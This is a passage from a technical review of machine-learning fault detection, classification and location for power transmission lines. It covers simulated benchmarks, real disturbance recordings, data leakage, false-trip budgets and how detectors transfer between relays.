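| Fault resistance | 0.1 to 10 ohms | Faults through trees, dry soil or road surfaces |
| Line length | 10 to 60 km | Very short urban lines; long lines, such as the 118.5 km line in Vietnam |
| Reactance per km | 0.35 to 0.45 ohms | Most underground cables; lines with series capacitors |
| Capacitance per km | 8.5 to 10 nanofarads | Underground cables, with many times more |
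| Source short-circuit power | 90 to 1,000 MVA | Strong substations with higher fault currents |
| Source voltage | 95% to 105% of nominal | Voltage that another disturbance has already pulled down |
| Active power of each load | 20 to 50 megawatts | Very light load; local generation that sends power back |
| Faults per episode | One | A fault that spreads to another phase; reclosing onto a fault |

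The limit on fault resistance may matter most. A tree contact of 100 ohms can draw at most about 520 amperes from a 90 kV line, not much more than the largest load currents in the dataset. Waqas and colleagues tested their classifiers on resistances up to 250 ohms, which they describe as practical operating conditions. A perfect score on PROTECT-90 does not show how a classifier would perform on such high-resistance faults.

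The dataset also has no fault-free episodes, so any "no fault" examples have to come from the time before the short circuit or after its removal. *Controlled Comparison of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* keeps only 80 milliseconds on either side of the start of the fault, so its pre-fault windows show a network in steady operation. A false-trip rate from such windows would not measure how the model responds when someone energises a transformer.

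The simulated faults also end unrealistically. In one example that Oelhaf and colleagues plot, a short circuit between phases b and c lasts 230 milliseconds before the simulation removes it and the line stays in service. On a real line, the breakers would normally have opened by then. The waveforms are taken directly from the simulated conductors, so they lack the errors that current and voltage transformers add.

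### EvEMTBench: more networks and more kinds of event

*EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) addresses some of these gaps. It uses simulations of four networks between 20 and 345 kV, sampled at 9,600 Hz. Each simulation runs for 1.5 seconds, and the dataset keeps only the last half-second to exclude start-up effects. Besides short circuits, the simulations include switching operations and, on some networks, events such as generator trips.

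One of the networks is a 110 kV double-circuit line much like the one in PROTECT-90. Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues used 4,667 fault simulations from it, with varying loads, sources, fault positions, inception angles and fault impedances. About 68% of their windows contain part of a fault, whereas almost none of the windows processed by a relay in service would. The share of windows a model classifies correctly on this set is therefore a poor guide to its alarm record over a year.

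EvEMTBench combines random sampling with fixed grids. One group of simulations varies the network layout, the operating state and the fault. A second fixes the layout and varies the rest. A third also fixes the operating state and steps through chosen fault settings. On the double-circuit network, with measurements from both ends of the line, the same models had an average location error of 16.1% of line length on the randomised test cases and 5.2% on the fixed ones. Oelhaf and colleagues warn against taking the lower error as evidence of robustness, because the fixed set has one operating point and only five fault positions.

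The wider range of events still leaves gaps. High-impedance faults appear only on the medium-voltage network, not on any of the transmission networks. Every episode contains an event. The dataset includes switching operations, but the benchmark's fault-detection task excludes them and measures false alarms only in windows before or after a fault. When a model gets measurements from just one relay, the benchmark always picks a relay on the faulted line, so it never tests whether a relay on a healthy neighbouring line would correctly not respond. The benchmark does not yet cover sensor errors or missing and delayed measurements.

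### When a simulation is good enough

No simulation reproduces everything, so each should be judged on whether it is accurate enough for the decision it supports. Robert Sargent, a specialist in simulation methods, divided this judgement into four questions: is the conceptual model right, does the code implement it correctly, are the data suitable, and does the output match the real system closely enough for the model's intended use?

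A simulation's conceptual model is its set of physical assumptions. Fault simulations often represent an arc as a fixed resistor, although an arc's resistance changes within each cycle and tends to grow as the arc lengthens. This simplification may make little difference to identifying the phases in a low-resistance fault, but it would matter for a model meant to recognise when an arc has gone out so that the breaker can reclose. Similarly, a weak voltage source can imitate the low fault current of a wind or solar plant, but not how the plant's control software shapes that current.

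Errors in the code are easier to find. An engineer can halve the time step and check that the waveforms barely change, or compare a simple case with a hand calculation such as the 6,100-ampere peak above. Labels need checking too. If a fault labelled "b to c" shows a large zero-sequence current, either the simulation or the label is wrong. The published checks for PROTECT-90 are simpler. Oelhaf and colleagues discarded runs in which the initial power-flow calculation failed and confirmed that the files had no missing values.

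Discarding failed runs can distort the data. A source of 90 MVA can deliver at most about 45 megawatts to a load that draws no reactive power. Beyond that, the voltage collapses. The two loads in PROTECT-90 together draw between 40 and 100 megawatts, so when one source is disconnected and the other is very weak, most randomly generated cases have no solution. The designers set the range of source strengths low to represent grids with more inverter-based generation, but discarding failed runs probably removed many of the weakest cases.

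Data validity concerns the numbers that go into the model. PROTECT-90 draws its electrical parameters independently, whereas on a real power network the load, the running generators and the voltages tend to change together. It also has roughly equal numbers of single-phase, phase-to-phase, two-phase-to-earth and three-phase faults. This balance helps a neural network learn the rare types, but the neural network's average score on the dataset does not predict its performance on a line where most faults involve one phase. The PROTECT-90 paper is also inconsistent about whether the waveforms are primary values, from the line itself, or secondary values, from the instrument transformers. At 90 kV, the two voltages differ by a factor of about 900.

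The hardest requirement to meet is operational validity. An engineer could test it by taking a recorded fault whose type and position a repair crew had confirmed, simulating it under the same conditions, and comparing the waveforms. The PROTECT-90 paper makes no such comparison, and in EvEMTBench, Oelhaf and colleagues leave the move from simulated to field data for future work. For wind, solar and battery plants, *EMT data generation* cites a 2023 guideline in which NERC recommends quality checks and verification for EMT models.

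The accuracy a simulation needs also depends on the task. A 3% error in the modelled reactance per kilometre hardly affects fault classification, but it shifts the estimated location of a fault 30 km along the line by almost a kilometre.

### Recordings from real networks

The closest real counterpart to PROTECT-90 comes from RTE, the French transmission operator. In *Electrical Signals Databases*, Presvôts and Prevost (2024) published 12,053 recordings from RTE's 90 kV lines, also sampled at 6,400 Hz. Each recording lasts 3.28 seconds and contains three voltages and three currents. The recorder stored currents in steps of about 4.3 amperes and voltages in steps of about 18 volts, so the waveforms are coarser than simulated ones.

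Presvôts and Prevost describe all the recordings as faults, which RTE selected by the shape of their waveforms. Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Inception Detection in Real-World Disturbance Data for Power System Protection*, concluded from the waveforms that the recordings were a mixture of faults and switching events. The files do not give the type, position or start time of any event. Because RTE selected the recordings by shape, they also cannot show how often each kind of event occurs.

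Other collections describe their recordings in more detail. Oak Ridge National Laboratory manages the Grid Event Signature Library, which holds anonymised voltage, current and frequency data from utilities and research institutions. Researchers can search it by type of sensor or by event, such as a blown transformer, and more than 350 people had used it by July 2024, according to CleanTechnica's *Library of operating data enables analysis of complex electric grid* (2024). Evdakov and colleagues published a dataset of real oscillograms (recorded waveforms) in *Scientific Data* in 2026, and Oelhaf and colleagues list it in EvEMTBench as a source of labelled substation recordings. These measured collections include the noise and sensor errors that simulations omit, but a researcher cannot repeat a recorded fault with a different resistance to see what changes.

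### Adding start times to the French recordings

In June 2026, Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues published a detector that estimates when the fault in each RTE recording begins. It uses fixed rules instead of a trained network. The detector cuts the waveforms into cycles of 128 samples and measures, among other things, the rise in current, the drop in voltage, and the negative- and zero-sequence currents relative to the positive-sequence current. It compares each measurement with its values in the first 12 cycles of the recording, which it assumes are normal.

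The comparison uses the median m and the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance from that median:

z = (x − m) / (1.4826 · MAD)

Suppose five early cycles have imbalance ratios of 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.60, the last caused by a brief disturbance. The median is 0.03 and the MAD is 0.01, so a later value of 0.20 scores 11.5, well above the detector's usual threshold of 4. With the mean and standard deviation instead, it would score only about 0.3, because the 0.60 inflates both.

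Each measurement that crosses its threshold adds points to a score. A high score counts as a fault if the main signs persist for most of four cycles, while a lower score counts only with strong evidence of a sudden transient. Other rules reject patterns typical of load changes and resonance. A separate fast path checks individual samples for a jump in zero-sequence current, so it can time an earth fault to within a fraction of a cycle.

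Reviewers examined 300 recordings to test the detector. It found 141 of the 146 faults (96.6% recall) and correctly rejected 117 of the 154 recordings without a fault (76.0%). Of its 178 detections, 141 were right (79.2% precision). A simpler detector that checked only for a rapid change in phase current found 39.7% of the faults.

The median timing error was 4.2 milliseconds. Of the correct detections, 70.2% were within 20 milliseconds of the time the reviewers marked and 98.3% were within 40. The test was generous because it counted estimates up to 40 milliseconds off as correct and let the reviewers see the detector's estimate while they judged the waveform, which may have biased their marks towards it.

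The detector found a start time in 5,959 of the 12,053 recordings (49.4%). If its precision were the same across all recordings as in the sample of 300, about 1,240 of these detections would be false. This estimate is rough because the researchers deliberately drew the sample from different branches of the detector and from its rejections. The share of recordings that contain faults may also differ from 49.4%, because that figure includes false detections and leaves out missed faults.

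These start times would be useful suggestions for a human labeller but poor ground truth for a network. Almost 30% of the correct detections are more than 20 milliseconds off, which with a 20-millisecond window can cause normal waveform to be labelled as a fault, or the reverse. A network trained on such labels would also tend to reproduce the detector's mistakes, and if the test labels came from the same detector, reproducing them would raise its score.

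The labels may also include few three-phase faults, because every detection showed negative-sequence current, which a perfectly balanced three-phase fault does not produce. Keeping only the fast-path detections would improve accuracy, since 71 of the 80 in the reviewed sample were correct and their median timing error was 2.5 milliseconds. But that set would contain few phase-to-phase faults, because the fast path detects faults by their zero-sequence current.

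## What near-perfect test scores measure

Researchers have reported accuracies close to 100% for several years. In *Classification of Transmission Line Ground Short Circuit Fault*, Guo, Tian and colleagues (2022) trained a convolutional network on simulations of a 39-bus system and reported that it identified the fault type with 99.95% accuracy. Radhi and colleagues had reported 100% in one of their tables a year earlier. Neither score is much evidence of how the network would perform on a working line.

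The 100% score comes from 28 test patterns. If a classifier makes no errors in n independent tests, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 28 patterns, that is roughly 10%. Abukhousa and colleagues also scored 100% for identifying the faulted line, but on 1,230 test faults, which lowers the limit to 0.24%. This limit applies only to further faults from the same simulations.

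Guo and colleagues tested on a fifth of their 5,000 simulations, which is an adequate sample, but the test cases closely resemble the training cases. All the faults occur at 24 fixed points near busbars. Ten fault types at 24 points make 240 combinations, so each appears about 17 times in the training set if the simulations are spread evenly. The splitting method also picks training examples that lie far apart, which tends to leave the test cases in between them. The score therefore shows that the network can recognise a familiar fault when the load changes. It doesn't measure false alarms, because every simulation contains a fault.

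### Windows from one fault in both training and test sets

Data leakage occurs when information about the test examples reaches the model during training. It happens easily with waveforms, because one fault yields many overlapping windows. If a 20-millisecond window advances 5 milliseconds at a time, neighbouring windows share three-quarters of their samples. If a researcher then shuffles all the windows and puts 80% of them in the training set, 96% of the test windows will have at least one of their two neighbours in the training set. A network can score well by reproducing the neighbour's label, which would not help with a new fault.

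Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, measured this effect on relay and phasor data from a laboratory test grid. The data came in 15 files with many near-duplicate rows, and the models had to tell cyberattacks from natural events. A tree-based model reached a macro-F1 of 0.905 with the data split row by row, but only 0.594 with whole files held out for testing. Random guessing scores about 0.50. Five earlier studies of the same data had reported scores of 0.89 to 0.94, and all five took both training and test rows from every file. Some of the drop may reflect real differences between the files, and the gap was smaller on the paper's other datasets.

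Vibration recordings of faulty bearings show a similar pattern. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) scores models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. It reports a perfect AUC for a model when recordings of the same bearings appeared in both training and test data. With separate bearings, the AUC was 94.8% for inner-race faults, 78.7% for ball faults and 53.9% for outer-race faults, barely better than chance.

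Public datasets can contain leakage before anyone trains a model. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined 128 standard time-series datasets and found that the test set was not independent of the training set in 41 of them. In *A Hybrid Two-Stage Machine Learning Pipeline for Fault Detection and Classification*, Manikshete, Gujarathi and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a public set of simulated line faults. All 7,861 rows of one of its two files also appear in the other. The researchers merged the files before splitting the data, but they describe splitting individual samples rather than whole events, so samples from one fault may still have ended up in both the training and test sets.

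The remedy is to split the data into training and test sets before cutting it into windows. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) assigns separate chunks of the raw signal to each set and computes the scaling values from the training data alone. For line faults, the natural chunk is the episode. The PROTECT-90 benchmarks described earlier keep each episode whole, so their high scores do not come from overlapping windows. However, they test new faults on the same simulated network, which is easier than generalising to another relay or line.

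### Rare faults and common windows

Accuracy can be high simply because one class is common. In the fault-classification benchmark of Oelhaf and colleagues, a model that always predicts "no onset" is 89.7% accurate, and the rarest fault type makes up 0.83% of the windows.

Macro-F1 exposes this model. The F1 score of a class combines precision, the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct, with recall, the share of the true examples that it finds:

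F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The model has an F1 of 0.946 for "no onset" (precision 0.897, recall 1) and zero for each of the ten fault types. Its average F1 over the eleven classes is therefore 0.946 / 11, or about 0.09.

The class balance depends heavily on the labelling rule. Under the broader rule of Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues, a model that always predicted "fault" would be 68% accurate. Neither dataset has the class balance of normal service. If a line has three faults a year and its breakers clear each in a tenth of a second, a model that never predicted a fault would be right 99.999999% of the time.

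A false-alarm rate that is tolerable on a test set can be too high in service, where faults are much rarer. Manikshete and colleagues detected 92.0% of fault samples with a false-alarm rate of 5.3% on the larger of their two datasets, in which 88.1% of samples are normal. Out of 1,000 samples, that gives about 109 correct alarms and 47 false ones. On a line that is healthy almost all the time, nearly every alarm would be false at the same rates.

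### A fault time that the relay would not know

Guo and colleagues knew from the simulation settings when each fault started, and they gave their network the 40 milliseconds that followed. The PROTECT-90 classifiers described earlier also relied on a known start time. In service, a detector or some other trigger would have to start the classifier.

When a fault classifier runs after a detector, it can only classify the faults the detector finds, so the detector's misses lower the accuracy of the whole system. Manikshete and colleagues built a system of this kind and reported results for the detector and classifier separately. The classifier was 99% accurate on the faults the detector had found. With missed faults counted as errors, accuracy ranged from 88.8% to 95.8%, depending on the fault type. It was lowest for single-phase-to-earth faults, the most common type on overhead lines. The detector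 found only 88.9% of these, and the classifier correctly identified 99.9% of the ones it received.

A model run along a continuous recording does not need to be given the fault's start time. *The Price of a Cycle* (2026) does this on a simulated 9-bus system and reports a false-fault rate of 0.208% for its best model. The model's confidence falls near the start and end of each fault, where the window contains both normal and faulted waveform. A test that uses only windows aligned with the fault leaves out most of these mixed windows.

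### Measurements from every relay at once

Guo and colleagues' neural network received 128 channels of power, voltage and phase-angle data from 32 lines at once, whereas a conventional relay uses six channels. The main PROTECT-90 results also depend on synchronised measurements from all eight relay locations. In service, such inputs would require fast communication between substations, and the model would need to handle link failures.

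Fault classification gets only slightly worse without the extra measurements. In the framework paper by Oelhaf and colleagues, the perceptron's macro-F1 fell from 0.991 with all eight locations to an average of 0.986 with one, and was 0.975 at the worst location. Gradient boosting with 50-millisecond windows fell further, from 0.982 to an average of 0.952, and to 0.900 at the worst location. A high average across relays therefore doesn't rule out one that performs much worse than the others.

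Naming the faulted line is harder with fewer measurements. From voltages alone, the convolutional network of Abukhousa and colleagues named the correct circuit only 53.09% of the time, with a macro-F1 of 37.03%. A perceptron scored 50.57% and 29.56%. The gap between accuracy and macro-F1 suggests that the networks usually found the right pair of parallel circuits but tended to name the same circuit of each pair. A network that always did this would have an accuracy of 50% but a macro-F1 of only 33%, because it would never name two of the four circuits. If it instead picked at random within the right pair, it would score about 50% on both measures. A relay acting on the networks' labels would usually respond to a fault on the rarely named circuit by disconnecting the healthy one beside it.

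### Seven dimensions of a study

In August 2026, Oelhaf and colleagues proposed a seven-dimension framework for what a study must report before anyone can interpret its score. The right-hand column of the table applies it to the 99.95% result.

| Dimension | What a study must state | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Protection objective | The task and the form of the answer | Ten fault types, with no "no fault" answer |
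| Physical system scope | Network, operating range, faults, other disturbances and data source | Simulated 39-bus system with varying loads and 24 fixed fault points |
| Observability and measurements | What the model measures, where, and how the measurements are synchronised | Four quantities on each of 32 lines |
| Timing and decision windows | Reference time, window length and step between windows | One 40 ms window from the known start of the fault |
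| Targets and valid samples | How labels arise and which windows count | One label per simulation; every window contains a fault |
| Training and validation | How the data are split and where scaling values come from | 80% training, 20% test; scaling before the split |
| Outputs and diagnostics | Suitable scores, error patterns, robustness and running time | Accuracy and the average error in the class number |

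The score in the last entry is unsuitable. Guo and colleagues number the fault types from 1 to 10 and average the difference between the true and predicted numbers. Confusing type 1 with type 10 therefore counts nine times as much as confusing it with type 2, although the numbering has no electrical meaning.

Small choices in experimental setup can affect scores more than the choice of model. When Oelhaf and colleagues increased the step between 20-millisecond windows from 5 to 10 milliseconds, the macro-F1 of gradient boosting rose from 0.745 to 0.966, while the perceptron's fell by 0.008. Most of the apparent gap between the two models came from the window spacing.

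The framework makes studies comparable but sets no pass mark. A fully documented study can still leave out the conditions a particular utility cares about.

### Detectors with a fixed false-trip budget

In a separate assessment from November 2026, Oelhaf and colleagues tested detectors in terms closer to those of protection engineering. The detectors only had to decide whether there was a fault. Each examined 20-millisecond windows from the 9,022 PROTECT-90 episodes and made a decision every 2.5 milliseconds. The researchers sorted the windows by the moment at which they end:

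- **Deep pre-fault:** at least 40 milliseconds before the fault starts.
- **Near pre-fault:** within the last 40 milliseconds before the fault.
- **Onset:** the first window that ends at or after the start of the fault.
- **Developed fault:** every later window that ends while the fault is present.
- **Post-clearing:** at least 20 milliseconds after the fault ends, so that the window contains no faulted waveform.

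They divided the episodes into five groups and tested on each in turn, after training on the other four. They set aside 15% of the training episodes to choose the threshold above which the detector indicates a fault. They ran the whole procedure three times with different random seeds.

The threshold τ has to keep the false-trip rate (FTR) within a budget α. Among the thresholds that do so, the researchers choose the one with the lowest missed-trip rate (MTR):

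τ* = arg min MTR(τ), subject to FTR(τ) ≤ α

They set α to 1 in 1,000. The false-trip rate covers windows before the fault and after it clears, and the missed-trip rate covers windows in which the fault has developed. A "trip" here is only an indication from the detector, because the simulation has no breaker for it to open.

The three learned detectors were gradient-boosted trees, the compact convolutional network described earlier, and logistic regression, a linear model. The trees and the linear model used 304 features computed from the waveforms, such as peaks and measures of high-frequency energy. The fourth, a conventional detector used for reference, responds to unbalanced current.

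| Detector | AUC | Missed, developed fault | Missed, onset | False trips per window after clearing | Episodes with a false trip after clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.99999 | 0.007% | 2.1% | 0.138% | 11.3% |
| Convolutional network | 0.99970 | 0.008% | 10.8% | 0.122% | 12.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.99931 | 1.99% | 29.3% | 0.164% | 16.8% |
| Conventional reference | 0.96966 | 38.29% | 99.97% | 0.161% | 19.1% |

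All three learned detectors have an AUC above 0.999, yet logistic regression misses about 280 times as many developed-fault windows as the trees. AUC averages the detection rate over all false-trip rates from 0 to 100%. The budget allows only rates from 0 to 0.1%, a thousandth of that range. A detector that found no faults within the budget could still have an AUC of 0.999 if it found every fault at higher false-trip rates.

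The convolutional network missed 10.8% of onset windows, but this is less serious than it sounds. Because the network makes a decision every 2.5 milliseconds, an onset window contains at most 16 faulted samples out of 128. If the network misses the fault in that window, the next one, 2.5 milliseconds later, contains more of it. The network indicated the fault within 3.0 milliseconds in 95% of episodes and within 40 milliseconds in all of them. These times exclude filtering, computation and breaker operation.

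More dangerously, logistic regression sometimes withdrew a fault indication while the fault was still present. This happened in 11.1% of the episodes in which it indicated a fault, compared with 0.17% for the convolutional network.

The mix of faults also affects the averages. Logistic regression misses 4.83% of windows with single-phase-to-earth faults but only 0.18% of those with two-phase-to-earth faults. PROTECT-90 has about equal numbers of each fault family. If four in five faults were single-phase and the other families shared the rest equally, logistic regression's missed-trip rate would be about 4.1% instead of 1.99%. The convolutional network's rate would also double, but only to about 0.017%.

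All three learned detectors missed faults most often in the quarter of episodes with the highest fault resistance, so they may be less reliable on the high-resistance faults that PROTECT-90 leaves out.

### From a window to an episode

At 400 decisions per second, a false-trip limit of 1 in 1,000 would allow one false indication every 2.5 seconds if errors were spread evenly. In the assessment, they were concentrated after faults. The convolutional network's false-trip rate was about 0.02% before a fault and 0.122% after the fault was cleared.

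To see how 0.122% of windows becomes 12.7% of episodes, let p be the false-trip rate per window and N the number of windows after clearing. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false indication in an episode would be

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The published rates imply that N is about 160. With p at 0.00122, P is about 18%. The observed figure is lower because false indications tend to occur together. With the convolutional network, an affected episode has between one and two false indications on average. Requiring several consecutive indications might remove many of these, though each extra window would add a delay of 2.5 milliseconds. The assessment did not test such a rule.

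After breakers clear a fault on a neighbouring line, the voltages and currents on the healthy line take a moment to settle. A false indication during that moment could do real damage, because a relay that tripped on it would remove a second line just after the network had lost the first. The simulation reproduces this settling only roughly, because its faults vanish without any breaker opening.

Before the fault began, the convolutional network gave a false indication in only 0.104% of episodes, but each episode contains just a third of a second of pre-fault decisions. At the same rate, a relay in continuous service would give a false indication about every five minutes. The errors may come from a few unusual combinations of load and source strength, so most lines could have far fewer false indications and a few could have far more. The data include too little normal operation to show how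 often they would occur in service.

### The cost of a stricter budget

Lowering the budget reduces false indications but makes the detectors miss more faults. Oelhaf and colleagues repeated the test with two stricter budgets:

| False-trip budget | Missed, trees | Missed, convolutional network | Missed, logistic regression | Episodes with a false trip after clearing, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
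| 1 in 1,000 | 0.007% | 0.008% | 1.99% | 12.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.195% | 0.039% | 16.13% | 2.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.575% | 3.128% | 45.87% | 0.3% |

For the convolutional network, the first step cuts the share of affected episodes by a factor of six, while the missed-trip rate stays below 1 in 2,000. The second step raises the missed-trip rate eightyfold, to 3.1%. Which detector is best also depends on the budget, since the convolutional network misses fewer windows than the trees at a budget of 1 in 10,000 but twice as many at 1 in 100,000.

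The figures for the strictest budget, 1 false indication in 100,000 non-fault windows, are rough. The researchers had about 320,000 such windows for choosing each threshold, so the budget allowed only three false indications, and one or two unusual episodes could shift the threshold considerably. A missed window is not necessarily a missed fault, because the detector may respond to the fault in the next window.

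An engineer who uses the detector to sort recordings after an event could accept the loosest limit on false indications and discard them by eye. For automatic tripping, false indications in even 2.1% of episodes would be far too many without further checks before the breaker opens.

### Conventional fault location on the same data

Learned models need a conventional method beside them, since a relay or fault locator that already works is the alternative. For fault location, the framework paper uses the two-ended calculation mentioned earlier. It starts from the fact that the voltage at the fault is the same whether one calculates it from the left end of the line or the right. If m is the distance to the fault as a fraction of the line, Z the line's impedance, and V and I the voltage and current at each end, then

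V1 − m · Z · I1 = V2 − (1 − m) · Z · I2

Solving for m gives

m = (V1 − V2 + Z · I2) / (Z · (I1 + I2))

The fault resistance cancels out. The 100 km line from earlier has a reactance of 40 ohms. If there is a solid short circuit at 30 km, with 2,000 amperes flowing in from the left and 1,000 from the right, the voltages at the two ends are 24,000 and 28,000 volts. The formula gives 36,000 / 120,000, or 0.3 of the way along the line from the left.

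The table shows average errors as a share of line length. "Settled" means the method waited until its measurements had stabilised after the fault. The other results come from windows that contain the start of the fault.

| Method | Relay locations | 20 ms | 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-ended, settled | 2 | 2.74% | 1.57% |
| Two-ended | 2 | 5.42% | 3.62% |
| Perceptron | 8 | 10.20% | 9.92% |
| Perceptron | 2 | 19.65% | 19.62% |
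| One-ended, settled | 1 | 41.9% | 10.9% |
| Perceptron | 1 | 22.22% | 22.17% |

The headline comparison, 2.74% against 10.20%, is between methods that used different inputs. The perceptron had measurements from more locations, but the conventional method also had the faulted line, the fault type, and the line's length and impedance.

A network that isn't given the line length is at a severe disadvantage in PROTECT-90, where the length varies from 10 to 60 km between episodes. A reactance of 8 ohms could mean a fault a third of the way along a 60 km line or at the far end of a 20 km one. A network trained for one real line would not face this ambiguity, because the length would be fixed. The comparison therefore shows that the two-ended formula works well with the data a utility normally has, but it doesn't show how close a network could come to the formula's accuracy with the same data.

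Waiting for settled measurements explains part of the gap, but when both methods used the same kind of windows from the same two ends, the conventional method's error was still 5.42%, compared with 19.65% for the perceptron. With a single relay, which method is more accurate depends on the time available. The conventional method is worse than always guessing the midpoint at 20 milliseconds, but about twice as accurate as the perceptron at 50 milliseconds.

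### A weak reference for fault detection

The conventional detector in the November assessment is a much weaker baseline. It calculates the zero- and negative-sequence currents at all eight locations and indicates a fault when the largest exceeds a threshold. A balanced three-phase fault produces neither current once it has settled, so the detector misses 98.6% of the windows containing one. Three-phase faults make up about a quarter of all faults and account for nearly two-thirds of the detector's 38.3% missed-trip rate.

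The detector also misses 7.4% of single-phase-to-earth windows and 26.0% of phase-to-phase windows. The common threshold is probably part of the cause of these misses, because source strength in PROTECT-90 varies more than tenfold between episodes and one setting has to serve them all. A protection engineer would calculate a setting for the specific line and combine the detector with elements that respond to phase current or impedance. Oelhaf and colleagues therefore describe their detector as a limited reference, not a complete protection function. Its missed-trip rate is about 5,000 times that of the trees, but this ratio does not measure the advantage of machine learning over an installed relay.

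The learned detectors use synchronised currents from both ends of every circuit, so a fairer comparison would be with a conventional method that uses the same measurements. The obvious choice is a current-differential relay, which adds the currents flowing into the line at its two ends. On a healthy line they nearly cancel, and during a fault on the line their sum is the current feeding the short circuit. Such a relay detects three-phase faults as readily as other types of fault. It also identifies the faulted line, which none of the detectors in the assessment has to do.

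## Moving a trained model to another relay, line or network

Most of the scores so far come from models trained and tested on the same simulated network, with measurements from the same places. A utility with hundreds of lines would prefer to train one model and install it on all of them. Even if a model stays on one line, conditions there change as operators switch circuits and power plants open or close. In both cases the data in service differ from the training data, which machine-learning researchers call distribution shift.

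### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let x be a window of waveform and y its correct label. The training data come from a joint distribution with two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

*Transfer Learning for Fault Diagnosis of Transmission Lines* (Shakiba, Shojaee and colleagues, 2022) defines a "domain" by P(x), how often each waveform occurs, and a "task" by P(y | x), how likely each label is for a given waveform. In these terms, moving a fault classifier to a longer line changes the domain but not the task.

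If only the inputs change, the model receives unfamiliar waveforms, but the rule for labelling them stays the same. Suppose a utility strengthens the substation behind a relay, so that a fault from phase a to earth draws 9,000 amperes instead of 3,000. The correct label is still "a to earth", but no training window contained such a large current. Inverter-based generation also changes the inputs, often by making fault currents smaller.

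Faults may be more or less frequent at a model's new location even if faulted and healthy windows look the same. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of faulted and healthy windows gives a window a 99% probability of containing a fault, or odds of 99 to 1. If only one window in 10,000 contains a fault in service, the odds become 99 × 1/9,999, or about 1 to 100, so the window has only about a 1% probability of containing a fault. An engineer who knows the fault frequencies in training and in service can make this correction without retraining, provided the detector's probabilities were accurate at the training frequency.

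The relation between input and label can also change, so the same waveform can require a different label. If a relay measures a reactance of 30 ohms to a fault, the fault is on the protected line if the line's reactance is 40 ohms, but beyond it if the line's reactance is 25 ohms. A model trained to recognise faults on the 40-ohm line would wrongly place this fault on the 25-ohm line. It needs either the new line's parameters or new labelled examples. Fault-type classification is less affected, because a short circuit from phase a to earth has the same label on every line.

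### One detector at eight relays

In October 2026, Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues measured how a fault detector performs when moved from one relay to another. They used the simulated 110 kV double-circuit network from EvEMTBench, which has three buses (substations) in a row, with two relays at each outer bus and four at the middle one. For each relay, they trained a perceptron on that relay's three voltages and three currents to detect a fault anywhere in the network.

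Each of the eight detectors was then tested at all eight relays, giving 64 source-target pairs, of which eight had the detector at the relay where it was trained and 56 had it at a different one. The experiment was repeated with five random seeds. Every relay used the same 701 test simulations, so a moved detector received the same faults, measured at a different relay. The class frequencies were therefore identical, and any loss of performance had to come from changed inputs or a changed relation between input and label.

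The researchers set each detector's threshold using validation data from its own relay, choosing the value that maximised the share of faults found minus the false-trip rate. They then kept the threshold fixed so that data from the new relay could not influence it.

| Measure | Same relay | Other relays | Worst pair in each seed, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.1% | 67.5% | 57.3% |
| F1 | 0.730 | 0.734 | 0.575 |
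| AUC | 0.793 | 0.749 | 0.681 |
| False-trip rate | 8.8% | 34.1% | 90.8% |
| Missed-trip rate | 39.9% | 31.8% | 57.3% |

When a detector is moved to another relay, its average F1 hardly changes, but its false-trip rate nearly quadruples. Out of 1,000 windows, about 680 contain part of a fault. At the relay it was trained on, a detector detects about 409 of these and gives 28 false indications. At another relay, it detects 464 and gives 109 false indications. The extra detections almost offset the extra false indications in F1, but only because faults are so common in this dataset. If 1% of windows contained a fault, the same error rates would mean that moving the detector cut F1 from about 0.12 to 0.04.

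### Why the failure has a direction

The damage depends on where the detector comes from and where it goes:

| Move | Pairs | False-trip rate | Missed-trip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between relays at the same bus | 16 | 9.6% | 38.5% |
| From one outer bus to the other | 8 | 13.2% | 40.5% |
| From an outer bus to the middle | 16 | 36.0% | 36.1% |
| From the middle to an outer bus | 16 | 67.0% | 16.6% |

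Detectors from the middle bus rarely miss a fault at the outer buses, but only because they indicate one most of the time.

Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues don't give a physical reason for the asymmetry. The direction of power flow could explain it, although their experiment doesn't test this. If the sources feed the outer buses, as in the similar PROTECT-90 network, power in normal service often flows towards the middle. A relay at an outer bus then measures power entering its line most of the time, whereas a relay at the middle bus measures this mainly during a fault on its line. A detector trained at the middle bus could therefore learn to treat power entering the line as a sign of a fault, and would then indicate a fault almost constantly at an outer bus.

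The AUC fell much less than the false-trip rate rose, which suggests that many of the false trips came from a threshold that was wrong for the new relay. An engineer could reset the threshold at each new relay using fault-free measurements, which every relay has in abundance. The thresholds were deliberately kept fixed, so it is unknown how much resetting them would help.

### Why distance did not predict the failure

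A utility would like to know in advance which relays it can safely move a detector to. It might be able to predict this by comparing the 128 numbers that the perceptron's last hidden layer computes for windows from each relay. A linear classifier using these numbers identified the correct bus for 70.9% of windows, against 50% for always choosing the middle bus, so they contain some information about location.

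For one seed, the researchers measured the distance between the two relays' sets of numbers using the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two sets have the same distribution and grows as they diverge. Across the 56 pairs, a larger distance between healthy windows went with slightly fewer false trips (correlation −0.38, rank correlation −0.19). For faulted windows and missed trips, the rank correlation was close to zero.

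Distance is a poor guide because it doesn't account for the decision threshold. Suppose a detector indicates a fault when its score exceeds 0, and healthy windows at its own relay score about −1. At a second relay they score −4, which is a large but harmless shift. At a third they score 0.5, which is a smaller shift, but every healthy window now produces a false indication. Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that a detector indicating a fault for nearly every healthy window may pack those windows into a compact region, which can reduce the measured distance.

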